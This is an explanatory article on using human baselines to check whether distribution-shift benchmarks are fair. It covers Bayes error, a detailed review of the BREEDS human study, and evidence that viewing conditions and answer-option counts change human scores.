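# Using human baselines to validate distribution-shift benchmarks

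## What can a low score on shifted data mean?

A machine-learning model learns from examples. In classification, the simplest case, each example pairs an input (a photograph, say) with a label ("dog"), and training adjusts the model until its answers mostly match the labels. Developers then score the model on test data, which are examples held back from training. Traditionally the test data come from the same pool as the training data, so a high score means that the model does well on new examples from that pool, but it is poor evidence of how the model will do on data from a new hospital or a new camera.

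A distribution-shift benchmark is a set of test items that differ in some chosen way from a model's training data. The training data come from the *source distribution*, and the shifted items come from the *target distribution*. A model's source accuracy is its accuracy on source items held out of training, and its target accuracy is its accuracy on the shifted items. Its *accuracy drop* is source accuracy minus target accuracy.

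A large drop in score on shifted data can mean that the model is brittle, but it can also come from the test itself. One way to find out is to give the same items to people. The score they reach under a stated procedure is called a *human baseline*.

### Kinds of shift

The easiest way to make a shift is to corrupt the inputs by adding blur, fog or noise to source photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls such shifts synthetic and uses "natural" only for shifts that rely on unmodified images.

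A change of data source is natural in this sense. For example, a team might train a tumour detector on tissue slides from some hospitals and test it on slides from another. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten tasks drawn from real applications, including this one.

A *subpopulation shift* keeps the classes and changes the kinds of example inside them. If every dog in the training data is a poodle or a terrier, then a test on Dalmatians is a subpopulation shift; the example comes from Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write this kind of shift compactly. Let each subpopulation *g* have its own distribution P_g. Then

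P_source = Σ α_g P_g  and  P_target = Σ β_g P_g,

where the weights α_g and β_g give the share of each subpopulation and sum to one. The shift is the change from α to β. Dalmatians have α = 0 and β above 0: the model never saw one, and now it must name them.

Success on one kind of shift is weak evidence of success on another. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under 213 conditions. They found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones.

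### Four explanations of a low score

Suppose that a classifier scores 98% on source items and 85% on target items. What went wrong?

The model may have relied on cues that no longer hold. Cows in training photographs mostly stand on grass, so a model can score well by detecting grass and then fail on a cow at the beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many such cases, including a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data and surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Models trained on wildlife camera images can rely on the background in a similar way, because each camera stays in one place and its background hardly changes. *Recognition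 in Terra Incognita* (2018) documented poor generalisation to new camera locations. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) includes a test that replaces the jaguar with a black silhouette to show how much a match depends on the habitat.

A second possibility is that the target items are harder for any observer. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields and tested on North American ones. Farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, and tightly packed heads are harder to tell apart. If the North American fields are denser, the model's score will fall, but a model trained on those fields would also score low. The drop from the European score to the North American score then overstates the effect of the shift.

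A low score can also mean that the labels are wrong or that more than one answer is defensible. These problems are common enough to distort whole benchmarks. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) studied ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which two separate teams have relabelled by hand, and examined the 1,892 that 66 standard classifiers all get wrong. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a model could name something in the picture and still be marked wrong. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object that no model could name, which is what a collection of hard images should contain. Benchmarks for the strongest current models have the same problem. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded six physics benchmarks, found flaws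 in all of them, and traced 63% of the error cases they audited to the benchmark rather than the model.

Finally, the input may no longer determine the answer. If a photograph is blurred enough, nobody can tell which breed of dog it shows. Geirhos and colleagues give the limiting case of a model trained on natural images and tested on white noise, which is a shift but has no correct label. The problem can be harder to notice in tabular data. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) discusses a model that predicts from demographic records whether a person has a job. It is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. People with identical records may have different chances of employment in the two states, in which case the answer depends partly on something the record leaves out.

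Cai and colleagues also offer a statistical method for dividing such a drop by cause. It finds inputs common to both distributions and splits the extra error into three parts, due to: a larger share of familiar but difficult inputs, a changed relation between input and answer, and inputs that were rare or absent in training. This helps in deciding what to fix, but it does not settle whether the test was fair. Because the method measures only the model's errors, it cannot distinguish unfamiliar inputs that the model never learned to read from those that contain no answer.

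### The best possible score

Statisticians have a name for the floor under all errors. The *Bayes error* of a task is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on it, however clever and however well trained. For a task with two classes, let η(x) be the probability that an item with input x belongs to class 1. The best anyone can do is to name the likelier class each time, and this goes wrong with probability min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}. As Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, set out, the Bayes error is the average of that quantity over all inputs:

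Bayes error = E[min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}].

Suppose the classifier that fell from 98% to 85% had to choose between two classes. Suppose also that every source item is answerable, but 20% of the target items are so degraded that one can only guess. The lowest possible error rate is 0.5 on those items, where η is 0.5, and zero on the other 80%. The Bayes error on the target is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1, so the best possible score is 90%.

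The model's score fell 13 points, from 2 points below the highest possible score on the source data to 5 points below it on the shifted data. The highest possible score therefore fell by 10 points, and the model's own shortfall grew by 3. Someone who saw only the two headline scores would have missed this and called the model brittle. If it guesses right on half of the unanswerable items, it still gets about 94% of the answerable ones right.

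Wrong labels lower the ceiling in the same way. If the inputs are perfectly clear but an annotator flips one label in ten at random, the Bayes error is again 0.1, and a flawless observer scores 90%. The Bayes error can therefore be used to work out how much room a model has to improve, but not whether the limit comes from bad labels or bad inputs.

The example assumed that η was 20%, but for a real benchmark someone has to measure it, because looking at a photograph doesn't reveal its value.

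### What a successful person proves

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any possible classifier can achieve, and a person who looks at the items and answers is one such classifier. So the error rate of any observer, human or not, is an upper limit on the Bayes error. If a careful person scored 97% on a large sample of the target items above, the explanation for the 20% would be false, because skill cannot predict a coin flip and lucky guesses would not continue over many items.

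Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) apply this argument to SQuAD in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. In SQuAD, a system reads a Wikipedia passage and picks out the words that answer a question. The researchers built new test sets in the same way from other kinds of text. They used the F1 score, which measures how much the chosen words overlap with the reference answer. On the original questions, the leading model, XLNet, and the human participants both scored 95.1. On questions about Amazon product reviews, XLNet fell to 81.7 and the people to 92.1. A score of at least 92 was therefore possible on the review questions, and XLNet fell about 10 points short of it. Miller and colleagues conclude that a change in the Bayes error cannot explain the models' entire drop. It might still explain part of it, because the people also lost 3 points and we can't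 tell why from their scores alone.

If people give the expected answer to nearly every target item, then few of the labels can be wrong, few of the inputs can lack an answer, and the items cannot be too hard for every observer. It is then no longer plausible to blame the test for a model's low score, and the remaining explanations concern the model. The model may have relied on a misleading cue, or it may never have learned what the new items require.

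If people learn the grouping from source examples and then sort the target items correctly, they show that the task has stayed the same, which a low Bayes error cannot show. Suppose someone swapped the names of the two classes throughout the target set. The Bayes error would not change, because a classifier that knew of the swap could undo it, but nobody who had learned the task from source data would have any reason to do so. Koh and colleagues remark that one cannot expect models to generalise to arbitrary shifts like this. Santurkar and colleagues tested people to check that the task had stayed the same.

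Having people check the labels takes less work than having them take the test. Taori and colleagues call the best attainable accuracy on the shifted set "a crucial question". They chose natural test sets that people had thoroughly reviewed, and reasoned that an ideal classifier should show no substantial gap on them. That reasoning depends on the review being accurate. One of their sets was ImageNetV2, a later re-creation of the ImageNet test set. Guo finds that of the ImageNetV2 images that all 66 classifiers get wrong, 67% are mislabelled according to an independent relabelling. These images are not typical of the set, so the finding does not overturn the drops that Taori and colleagues measured, but it does suggest that review leaves errors behind and that they are concentrated among the items on which models do worst. Confirming a displayed label is also easier than producing it from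 the picture.

Human success on a task shows that the input contains enough information to solve it, but people may fail even when that information is there, because it is in a form they cannot use. For example, radiologists widely believe that one can hardly tell a patient's race from a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays. The models reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.91 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some signal remained even when the researchers added noise to the images or shrank them to four pixels by four. A benchmark designer who relied on radiologists to decide whether such images contain the answer would have thrown out a solvable task.

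Something similar happens with the ordinary pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs shrunk to 32 pixels on a side. Its makers found the pictures by searching the internet for the name of each class, so the labels in effect date from before the shrinking. Other researchers later showed the shrunken versions to people and collected about 50 votes per image. Ushio and colleagues report that when the spread of those votes is treated as the true uncertainty, the resulting Bayes error is higher than the error rate of an actual neural network. No classifier can beat the real Bayes error in the long run. Unless the network had trained on the test images, the votes therefore exaggerate how uncertain the answers are, because people hesitate over pictures that still contain enough information to identify what they show.

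A poor human score therefore doesn't settle whether the shifted inputs contain enough information to determine the answers. Settling that takes other evidence, which need not come from humans. If a model trained on target data, called a *target-trained reference*, scores well, that also shows the information is there.

### The two-part check

A simple test of a distribution-shift benchmark is therefore whether models lose much accuracy between source and target while people lose little. Geirhos and colleagues proposed a similar test earlier. They wrote that a good test needs a clear shift, a well-defined intended solution, and items on which most current models struggle. Koh and colleagues ask for benchmarks that are "non-trivial but also possible to solve". Neither group includes a human baseline in its criteria, but a human baseline is a direct way to show that a solution exists.

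Without evidence that people can answer the shifted items, the test may be unfair. Models may be failing on items that nobody could answer, or losing points for correct answers, and a developer who works to raise the score would then be optimizing for noise. A benchmark is *tractable* if someone has worked out the right answers from the shifted inputs.

If models score as well on the target data as on the source data, a developer learns no more from the shifted items than from the ordinary test. Koh and colleagues left several real shifts out of their collection for this reason, including one between locations in images for autonomous driving. The absence of a drop is good news for anyone who wants to deploy such a model, but it gives researchers nothing to improve. It also depends on the models available at the time, so a benchmark that shows a drop one year can show none the next.

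Building a test from whatever models get wrong guarantees that models will do badly, but it can also fill the test with wrong labels. Guo found that the fewer images survive such a filter, the larger the share of them that are mislabelled. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one strong model misclassified in every one of 324 zoomed crops. Some of them come from ImageNet, and 32% of those have no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A also began with images that a model got wrong, but annotators then picked out the clear pictures of single objects. Guo puts its share of wrong labels at about 10%, no worse than ImageNet itself. The hand selection probably helped. The form of the filter may have helped too, since it let the model choose among only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Guo finds that narrowing the choice in this way lets fewer images through without raising the share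 of wrong labels among them.

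## How did BREEDS check that people can handle unseen subpopulations?

BREEDS is a set of image-classification tasks that test a model on kinds of object it never saw in training. To keep some breeds of dog out of the training data, for example, one has to know which breed each photograph shows, but most datasets only record that it shows a dog. Santurkar and colleagues solved this by starting with a dataset that has very fine labels and grouping them into broader classes.

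BREEDS used the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, which has separate classes for bloodhounds, Pekinese, Great Pyrenees and papillons. Grouping these four together as "dog" creates a *superclass*. The model has to name only the superclass, while the original labels still record which kind of dog is in each picture, so nobody has to annotate anything new.

A short program then creates the shift by drawing a fixed number of subclasses at random from each superclass and putting half in the source distribution and half in the target distribution. For example, a model trains on bloodhounds and Pekinese under the label "dog" and is then tested on whether it recognises Great Pyrenees and papillons as dogs. In the notation of the previous section, every subpopulation has either α = 0 or β = 0, so the two distributions share no subclasses.

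Keeping the source and target inside one dataset makes a low score easier to explain. A team that collects a new test set may unintentionally change the cameras, the websites or the instructions to annotators, but here the source and target photographs come from the same collection process. Santurkar and colleagues also expect the two sides to be about equally difficult because the split is random. That holds on average over many splits, but with only two subclasses on each side, a single split can still make one side harder than the other.

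### Rebuilding the hierarchy

ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, so its classes were already grouped. Santurkar and colleagues found those groupings unsuitable for three reasons.

WordNet groups things by function as well as by appearance. An umbrella and a roof are both "coverings", but nobody could learn from pictures of umbrellas that a roof belongs with them. Groups at the same depth in the hierarchy can also differ greatly in breadth. The part under "dog", for example, is 25 times larger than the part under "cat". Finally, a class can have several parents. In one set of superclasses that Minyoung Huh and colleagues derived from WordNet by automatic clustering in 2016, "covering" and "commodity" shared 49 ImageNet classes, so a photograph from any of those classes would have two correct answers.

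Any of these faults could produce a low target score even if the model were not brittle. Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited the hierarchy by hand. They deleted groupings that were not based on appearance, such as "covering", and moved their members elsewhere. They merged redundant levels and added others so that groups of similar breadth, such as "dog", "cat" and "flower", were at the same depth. They also dropped some ImageNet classes that did not fit anywhere. In the finished hierarchy, every class has a single parent, so no image belongs to two superclasses.

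The same problem led *ProHOC* (2025), a paper on recognising objects from outside a model's known classes, to reorganise a different ImageNet hierarchy. Some neighbouring classes in that hierarchy look nothing alike, such as the analog clock and the digital clock. BREEDS keeps those two together under "measuring instrument" in one of its tasks. Careful people can evidently disagree about what looks alike, which is a good reason to test a grouping on people who had no part in making it.

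### The four tasks

From the edited hierarchy Santurkar and colleagues built four tasks. The number in each name is the number of superclasses.

| Task | Source subclasses per superclass | Target subclasses per superclass | Some superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENTITY-13 | 10 | 10 | mammal, furniture, produce |
| ENTITY-30 | 4 | 4 | fruit, carnivore, footwear |
| LIVING-17 | 2 | 2 | ape, bear, parrot |
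| NON-LIVING-26 | 2 | 2 | fence, ball, timepiece |

LIVING-17 illustrates the shift. The source bears are sloth bears and American black bears, and the target bears are polar bears and brown bears. The source apes are gibbons and orangutans, and the target apes are gorillas and chimpanzees. For domestic cats, the model trains on tiger cats and Egyptian cats and is tested on Persian and Siamese cats.

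The man-made classes often require learners to generalize further. In NON-LIVING-26, the source dwellings are palaces and monasteries, while the target dwellings are mobile homes and yurts. The source timepieces are digital watches and stopwatches, and the target ones are digital clocks and parking meters. If it isn't reasonable to expect a learner who has seen only palaces and monasteries to group a yurt with them, we can learn little about a model from its failure on yurts.

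### What the annotators did

Santurkar and colleagues tested this with people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each job showed an annotator two unnamed groups of 20 photographs, both drawn from source subclasses. One group might contain sloth bears and black bears, and the other gibbons and orangutans.

Below them, the annotator saw 12 new photographs from the target subclasses of the same two superclasses. In this example, they would show polar bears, brown bears, gorillas and chimpanzees. The annotator had to place each photograph in one of the two groups, and the score was the share placed with their own superclass. The researchers cropped every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, the size the models received, and shuffled the order of the two groups.

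BREEDS withheld the group names so that annotators would rely on what they saw in the pictures, although anyone who knows what a bear is may well recognise the group anyway. The annotators' task is still close to a model's task in the benchmark, because they learn a grouping from source examples and must extend it to subpopulations that those examples did not include.

To limit the number of jobs, the researchers paired each superclass with three others chosen at random instead of testing every possible pair. Three annotators did each job for $0.15 each, so one pairing produced 36 judgements for $0.45. Over all four tasks, this comes to at most 258 pairings and less than $120 in payments for the target images, a small sum for checking a benchmark that researchers were still using six years later.

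In the first of the study's two controls, annotators saw the same kind of groups but sorted new photographs from the source subclasses, so there was no shift. This control was needed because people misclick, hurry and misunderstand instructions even without a shift. If annotators scored 90% on target images, one could not tell how many of the errors came from the shift without this comparison.

As a second control, BREEDS repeated the whole experiment with the groupings that Huh and colleagues had clustered from WordNet. If the hand editing had been worthwhile, people should find the edited groups easier to learn. BREEDS compared each task with the clustering closest to it in number of superclasses, but the matches were loose. ENTITY-13 was paired with a clustering into 36 superclasses, and ENTITY-30 with one into 127.

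### How people and models scored

Santurkar and colleagues report that people did well on source images and only slightly worse on target images in all four tasks, though they plot the average accuracies without printing the numbers. They conclude that the source and target images are "perceptually similar for humans" and that the tasks are therefore suitable for studying how robust models are.

People also did better with the edited groups than with the WordNet ones in every task, even on source images, where there was no shift. So the edited groups are easier to learn from examples. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from grouping by appearance, because the two sets of groupings also differed in how broad their classes were and whether those classes overlapped.

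Santurkar and colleagues trained six standard image classifiers of the time, from AlexNet to DenseNet-121, on the source images alone. On the full tasks, where the model must choose among all 13, 17, 26 or 30 superclasses, accuracy fell by more than 30 points in most cases. The figures for ResNet-50, a widely used network, are typical. The last column concerns a further experiment, described below.

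| Task | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) | Accuracy drop (points) | Target accuracy after retraining the last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENTITY-13 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 29.1 | 79.3 |
| ENTITY-30 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 38.1 | 77.6 |
| LIVING-17 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 34.2 | 86.0 |
| NON-LIVING-26 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 46.3 | 76.6 |

Models that were more accurate on source images also kept a somewhat larger fraction of that accuracy on target images, but all of them were still much less accurate on target images.

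These drops shouldn't be compared with the human ones, because the annotators only ever chose between two groups. Santurkar and colleagues therefore gave their best model, DenseNet-121, a two-way version of the test. For an image from a given pair of superclasses, they counted whichever of the two the model gave the higher probability as its answer and ignored all other superclasses.

The model did clearly better than the annotators on source images but worse on target images. If the target images had simply been harder for everybody, one would expect both scores to fall and the model to stay ahead. The reversal is therefore stronger evidence that the model lost an ability people kept than a larger drop would have been.

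The model's lead on source images is unsurprising, because it had trained on all the source photographs, while an annotator had seen 20 from each group and was paid 15 cents. A more careful procedure would probably have raised human scores on both source and target images, which would shrink the model's lead on source images and make it look worse on target images.

### What retraining the last layer recovered

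The early layers of such an image classifier turn the picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer combines them into a score for each class. A model might fail on a papillon because its features leave out what makes a papillon look like a dog. It might also have useful features but combine them badly, because the only dogs in its training data were bloodhounds and Pekinese.

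To tell these apart, Santurkar and colleagues kept the features each model had learned from source images and retrained only the last layer, using labelled target images. For ResNet-50, this recovered between 58% (ENTITY-13) and 81% (LIVING-17) of the accuracy drop. The features therefore already contained much of the information needed to classify the target images, but models trained from the start on target images did better.

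These results also help show whether the test is fair. The models trained on target images are the target-trained reference described in the previous section, and they were tested on the full task with all the superclasses. Even the weaker variant, with only its last layer retrained, reached 76.6% accuracy on NON-LIVING-26. The Bayes error there is therefore at most about 23%, so missing information in the photographs cannot explain why the original ResNet-50 got only 41.8% right.

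However, a model trained on target data can't show that the grouping makes sense, because it would learn a senseless grouping just as easily. That evidence has to come from the annotators, who had only source examples to guide them.

The researchers also tried training methods that had made models less sensitive to noise and other small image changes. One trained the network on pictures with random patches erased. Another, adversarial training, used pictures with tiny changes chosen to mislead the network. Both helped a little, but no method raised the ratio of target to source accuracy by more than a few percentage points. Adversarial training helped more after the researchers retrained the last layer. On LIVING-17, ResNet-50 then reached 87.2% accuracy on target images. Because these methods had helped much more against corrupted images, Santurkar and colleagues suggest that unseen subpopulations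 may require different methods.

### Two groups or twenty-six?

In the human study, annotators chose between two groups. Models are normally scored on choosing among 13 to 30, which is harder.

Suppose a classifier ranks all K superclasses for each image, and let r be the number of wrong superclasses that it ranks above the right one. On the full task it is correct only when r = 0. On a two-way task with a randomly chosen rival, it is wrong only if that rival happens to be one of the r, which has probability r/(K − 1). Averaged over all images,

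two-way accuracy = 1 − E[r]/(K − 1).

ResNet-50 misses 58% of the target images in NON-LIVING-26, where K is 26. If the right superclass came second every time the model missed, E[r] would be 0.58 and the model's two-way accuracy would be 1 − 0.58/25, or almost 98%. A model that fails on most of the full test could therefore, in principle, score almost perfectly on the two-way version that the annotators took. ResNet-50's real two-way score would be lower, since the right superclass won't always come second, but the example shows why one can't subtract a human drop on two-way sorting from a model's 46-point drop on the full task.

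The same arithmetic applies to people. If someone picks the right group 95% of the time against any single rival, and their mistakes against different rivals are independent, they would choose it over all 25 rivals on only about 28% of the images (0.95^25). Real mistakes are not independent, because a confusing photograph tends to be confusing whatever the alternative. In the extreme case, where the same images cause the mistakes against every rival, the person would score 95% on the full task. The two-way score alone is not enough to tell where between 28% and 95% people would fall.

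The study by Santurkar and colleagues supports the conclusion that the model fell behind people on two-way comparisons when the subclasses changed. It did not measure human performance on the full tasks, so we cannot tell how much of a 30-point or 46-point drop a person would have avoided. The target-trained models partly fill this gap by showing that the images contain enough information for the full task. However, the study has no example of a person or model doing well on the full task after learning only from source examples.

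### What an average over pairs can hide

The difficulty of a two-way choice depends mostly on the two groups. Fruit is easy to tell from ships, whatever the fruit, but harder to tell from vegetables, and ENTITY-30 includes both fruit and vegetables. Its source fruits are strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples, and its target fruits are acorns, buckeyes and two classes of corn. The source vegetables are zucchini, cucumbers, butternut squash and artichokes.

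An annotator choosing between these two groups could reasonably put an ear of corn with the vegetables, but that answer would count as wrong on the benchmark. Corn is botanically a fruit, but the pictures don't show that. This problem comes from grouping by meaning, and it makes the photograph an *ambiguous item*, one with more than one defensible answer.

The study would probably not have caught the confusion between fruit and vegetable. ENTITY-30 has 435 possible pairs of superclasses, and with three random partners for each superclass, the annotators saw at most 90 of them. The chance that fruit was paired with vegetable was about one in five. Even then, it would have been one of roughly 90 pairs and would hardly have changed the average. A model taking the full test chooses among all 30 superclasses, so "vegetable" is an option every time it classifies an ear of corn.

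Coverage was also incomplete within pairs. In ENTITY-13, a pair of superclasses has 20 target subclasses in total, so a job with 12 photographs could not include them all.

Santurkar and colleagues show how accuracy varied across the pairs. For target images, their charts run down to 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, and for NON-LIVING-26 down to 20%, which would mean that people consistently chose the wrong group. The charts plot the WordNet groupings on the same axes, so the lowest scores may well belong to those groupings. The charts do not identify the pairs, so a reader could not use them to remove the worst ones from the benchmark.

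The models' accuracy drops varied widely across superclasses. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that some superclasses may be broader than others, or that models may be more sensitive to the shift in some classes. Human scores for each superclass could help decide between these explanations. If people also struggle with a superclass, the grouping is probably too broad, but if they have no difficulty, the problem lies with the model.

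BREEDS also compared different ways of dividing subclasses between source and target. Placing similar subclasses on both sides made the shift mild, while keeping them on the same side made it harsh. Source accuracy hardly changed, but target accuracy was considerably lower under the harsh split. After the last layer was retrained, the models scored about the same on all the splits, so the harsh split had not made the images less informative. It may still have made it less reasonable to expect generalization from source to target. The human study covered the four standard tasks with their random splits, so its results may not hold for harsher ones.

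### BREEDS since 2020

Researchers have used BREEDS both as a finished benchmark and as a method for building new ones. The software library robustness includes a tool for applying the method to any dataset with a class hierarchy, and its guide, *Creating BREEDS subpopulation shift benchmarks*, explains how to group the classes and separate the subclasses. The tool makes new benchmarks easy to produce, but each new grouping needs a new human check, which the software can't do.

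Some later uses of BREEDS differ greatly from the original test. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) studies conformal prediction, in which a model outputs a set of labels built to contain the right one with a chosen probability. It borrows the BREEDS grouping but treats each superclass as a separate domain and has the model name the fine classes inside it. The shift is a change in how common each domain is. The 2020 human result does not apply here because those annotators never had to tell one breed from another.

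A BREEDS score measures performance on unseen subpopulations only if the model has not been trained on the target subclasses. The 2020 models met this condition because they were trained only on source images. One of the models in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* started from CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. Those images almost certainly included polar bears and papillons. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) make the general point in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that diverse enough training data leaves nothing outside the source distribution. A high BREEDS score from one of today's large general-purpose models would show that it recognises the animals, but not how well it handles animals it has never seen.

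Researchers are still using the tasks in 2026 to study questions beyond accuracy. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) uses LIVING-17 and NON-LIVING-26 to test whether a model that makes more mistakes on unseen subclasses also becomes less confident. For comparison, it corrupts ordinary images just enough to lower accuracy by the same amount, then checks whether confidence falls equally. It also uses a much larger set of the same type, with 25 broad categories, 383 subclasses for training and 3,872 unseen ones for testing.

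No one appears to have published a repeat of the BREEDS human study, whether with more pairs, with all the superclasses offered at once, or with better-paid annotators. Later work generally relies on the original validation, and *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey of the field, describes BREEDS as carefully validated by human annotators. The 2020 annotators saw none of the 3,872 unseen subclasses in the newer set, so their scores are not evidence that people would sort those correctly.

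## How much does a human score depend on how people are tested?

The human scores for BREEDS came from online crowd workers who chose between two groups. Experts, or people with more practice, would have scored differently, and the conclusion about the models might have changed too.

Readers of a benchmark paper can rarely judge how much such choices mattered. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 101 papers that introduce tests of visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. Fifty-two of the papers report no human baseline. Another 28 report a human score but not the number of people behind it. Only one mentions a time limit, and only one gives the screen resolution. The human studies may still have been careful, as Kang and colleagues point out, but nobody could repeat them from the published descriptions.

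Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, found similar problems when they reviewed 113 human baselines used in tests of large general-purpose models. They concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support claims of "super-human" performance, and they published a reporting checklist. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, and its items on human baselines would suit almost any benchmark. Under this standard, developers should describe the people tested and how they were recruited, report their scores, explain how their test differed from the model's, and describe how the testers elicited their performance. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer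 another point of comparison.

### Four ways to look at the same picture

Kang and colleagues also measured how much the testing procedure can change a human score. They took 96 items from each of ten existing benchmark sets, 960 in all, and cut every item down to the correct answer and one wrong one, so that guessing would score 50%. They showed pictures either for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short for people to move their eyes, or for as long as the person wanted. They asked the question either before the picture or only after it. A pattern of visual noise followed every picture.

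The main group was 100 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each answered 240 items across all four viewing conditions. Another 20 people did the same in a laboratory, and 33 more answered some of the items online with the original answer options. The 153 participants completed 35,136 trials in total. Kang and colleagues gave the same 960 items to 20 vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input. The table shows the online group's results on the two-option items.

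| Viewing condition | Picture shown for | Question first? | Human accuracy (%) | Models scoring higher, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | No | 66.9 | 13 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | Yes | 68.7 | 13 |
| Free viewing | As long as wanted | No | 75.8 | 7 |
| Guided search | As long as wanted | Yes | 81.0 | 6 |

Seven of the 20 models beat people or lose to them depending on a testing detail that most benchmark papers leave out. Extra viewing time had the largest effect, about 9 points. Seeing the question first added another 5 points when people could take their time but only about 2 points after a glimpse, presumably because knowing what to look for helps little without time to look. Picture size mattered less, with accuracy rising from 71.7% for pictures 2.5 inches wide to 74.4% at 6.7 inches.

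There is little reason to expect a harsh procedure to lower people's source and target scores equally, because its effect differs between benchmarks. Between the glimpse and guided search, people gained 6.7 points on SugarCrepe, a test of matching captions to pictures, and 24.4 points on RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes. If a benchmark had source items like SugarCrepe's and target items like RealWorldQA's, the human accuracy drop from source to target would be almost 18 points larger after a glimpse than under guided search. A researcher could then blame either the task or the model for the same drop in model accuracy, depending on how long people saw the pictures.

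Viewing conditions also affect which items people miss. Kang and colleagues compared the mistakes of people and models using *error consistency*, which measures how much two observers err on the same items, corrected for chance. Six of the models encode the picture before they receive the question. Five of these erred most like people who had only glimpsed the picture, though not much more than their low accuracy would predict. The other 14 models process the picture and question together. Eight of these erred most like people doing a guided search, and for the strongest models accuracy alone did not explain the resemblance. A study with only one viewing condition could not have found this difference. Even the closest resemblance between models and people was modest, at about 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement. By comparison, a person doing a guided search agreed with the majority of the others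 at 0.63.

### Why two human scores for V* differ by 38 points

In *V*\*, Wu and Xie (2023) built a test of 191 questions about small details, such as the colour of a clock, in large, crowded photographs. They report a human accuracy of 98.95%, or about two mistakes in the whole test. Kang and colleagues' online participants scored 60.6% under guided search and 48.0% after a glimpse, which is no better than guessing.

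The two studies used slightly different tests. Wu and Xie's score covers all 191 questions, many with four answer choices, while HumanVQA used 96 questions with two choices each. But fewer choices should have made the questions easier. An unlucky selection of 96 questions can't explain the gap either, because Wu and Xie's score allows for only about two mistakes across all 191.

Display size is a more likely cause. The V* photographs average 2,246 pixels across. On Kang and colleagues' laboratory monitor, a picture 6.7 inches wide spans about 600 pixels, so a typical photograph would lose almost three quarters of its horizontal resolution. Participants could not zoom in. Kang and colleagues suspect that many details were too small to see at any of the sizes they tested, and suggest adding a zoom condition to find out.

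Published human scores for two other benchmarks were closer to the guided-search scores. On Winoground, which also tests matching captions to pictures, the published score of 89.5% is within 2 points of the guided-search score. On MMVP, the published score is 95.7% and the guided-search score is 82.5%, even though the published scoring was stricter, giving credit only when both questions in a pair were answered correctly.

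The published score and the model results are good evidence that most V* photographs still contain the answer when shown on a screen. Someone who knew only the 60.6% might conclude otherwise and discard the benchmark. Eleven of the 20 models scored at least 72% overall. All eleven correctly answered 18 items that at most half of the guided-search participants got right, and nine of those items came from V*.

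### How the number of options changes a score

One part of the study kept the original answer options, four per item on average. Accuracy in that part was 16 to 21 percentage points lower than among the people who had answered the same 192 items with two options. Under guided search, for instance, accuracy was 57.8% with the original options and 73.6% with two.

Most of that difference is luck. Suppose people know the answer to a share *k* of the items and guess blindly on the rest, and let *c* be the chance of guessing right. Their accuracy is then

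a = k + (1 − k)c,  which gives  k = (a − c)/(1 − c).

With two options, c is 0.5, and an accuracy of 73.6% corresponds to knowing 47% of the answers. With four options, c is about 0.25, and 57.8% corresponds to 44%. People knew nearly as much in the four-option version but gained less from guessing. The calculation is rough because people can often rule out an option or two without knowing the answer, and different people took the two versions.

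By the same formula, a shift that lowers *k* by 20 points lowers accuracy by 20(1 − *c*) points, which is 10 points with two options and about 19 points with the 26 options of NON-LIVING-26. A two-way test, like the one the BREEDS annotators took, therefore makes people look less affected by a shift than a test with many options would.

### Who takes the test, and how hard they try

Expertise matters most when the answer depends on knowledge. Almost anyone can recognize a dog in a photograph, but many people could not identify it as a papillon, however long they looked. A low score from untrained people on a test of dog breeds would therefore reveal little about the photographs.

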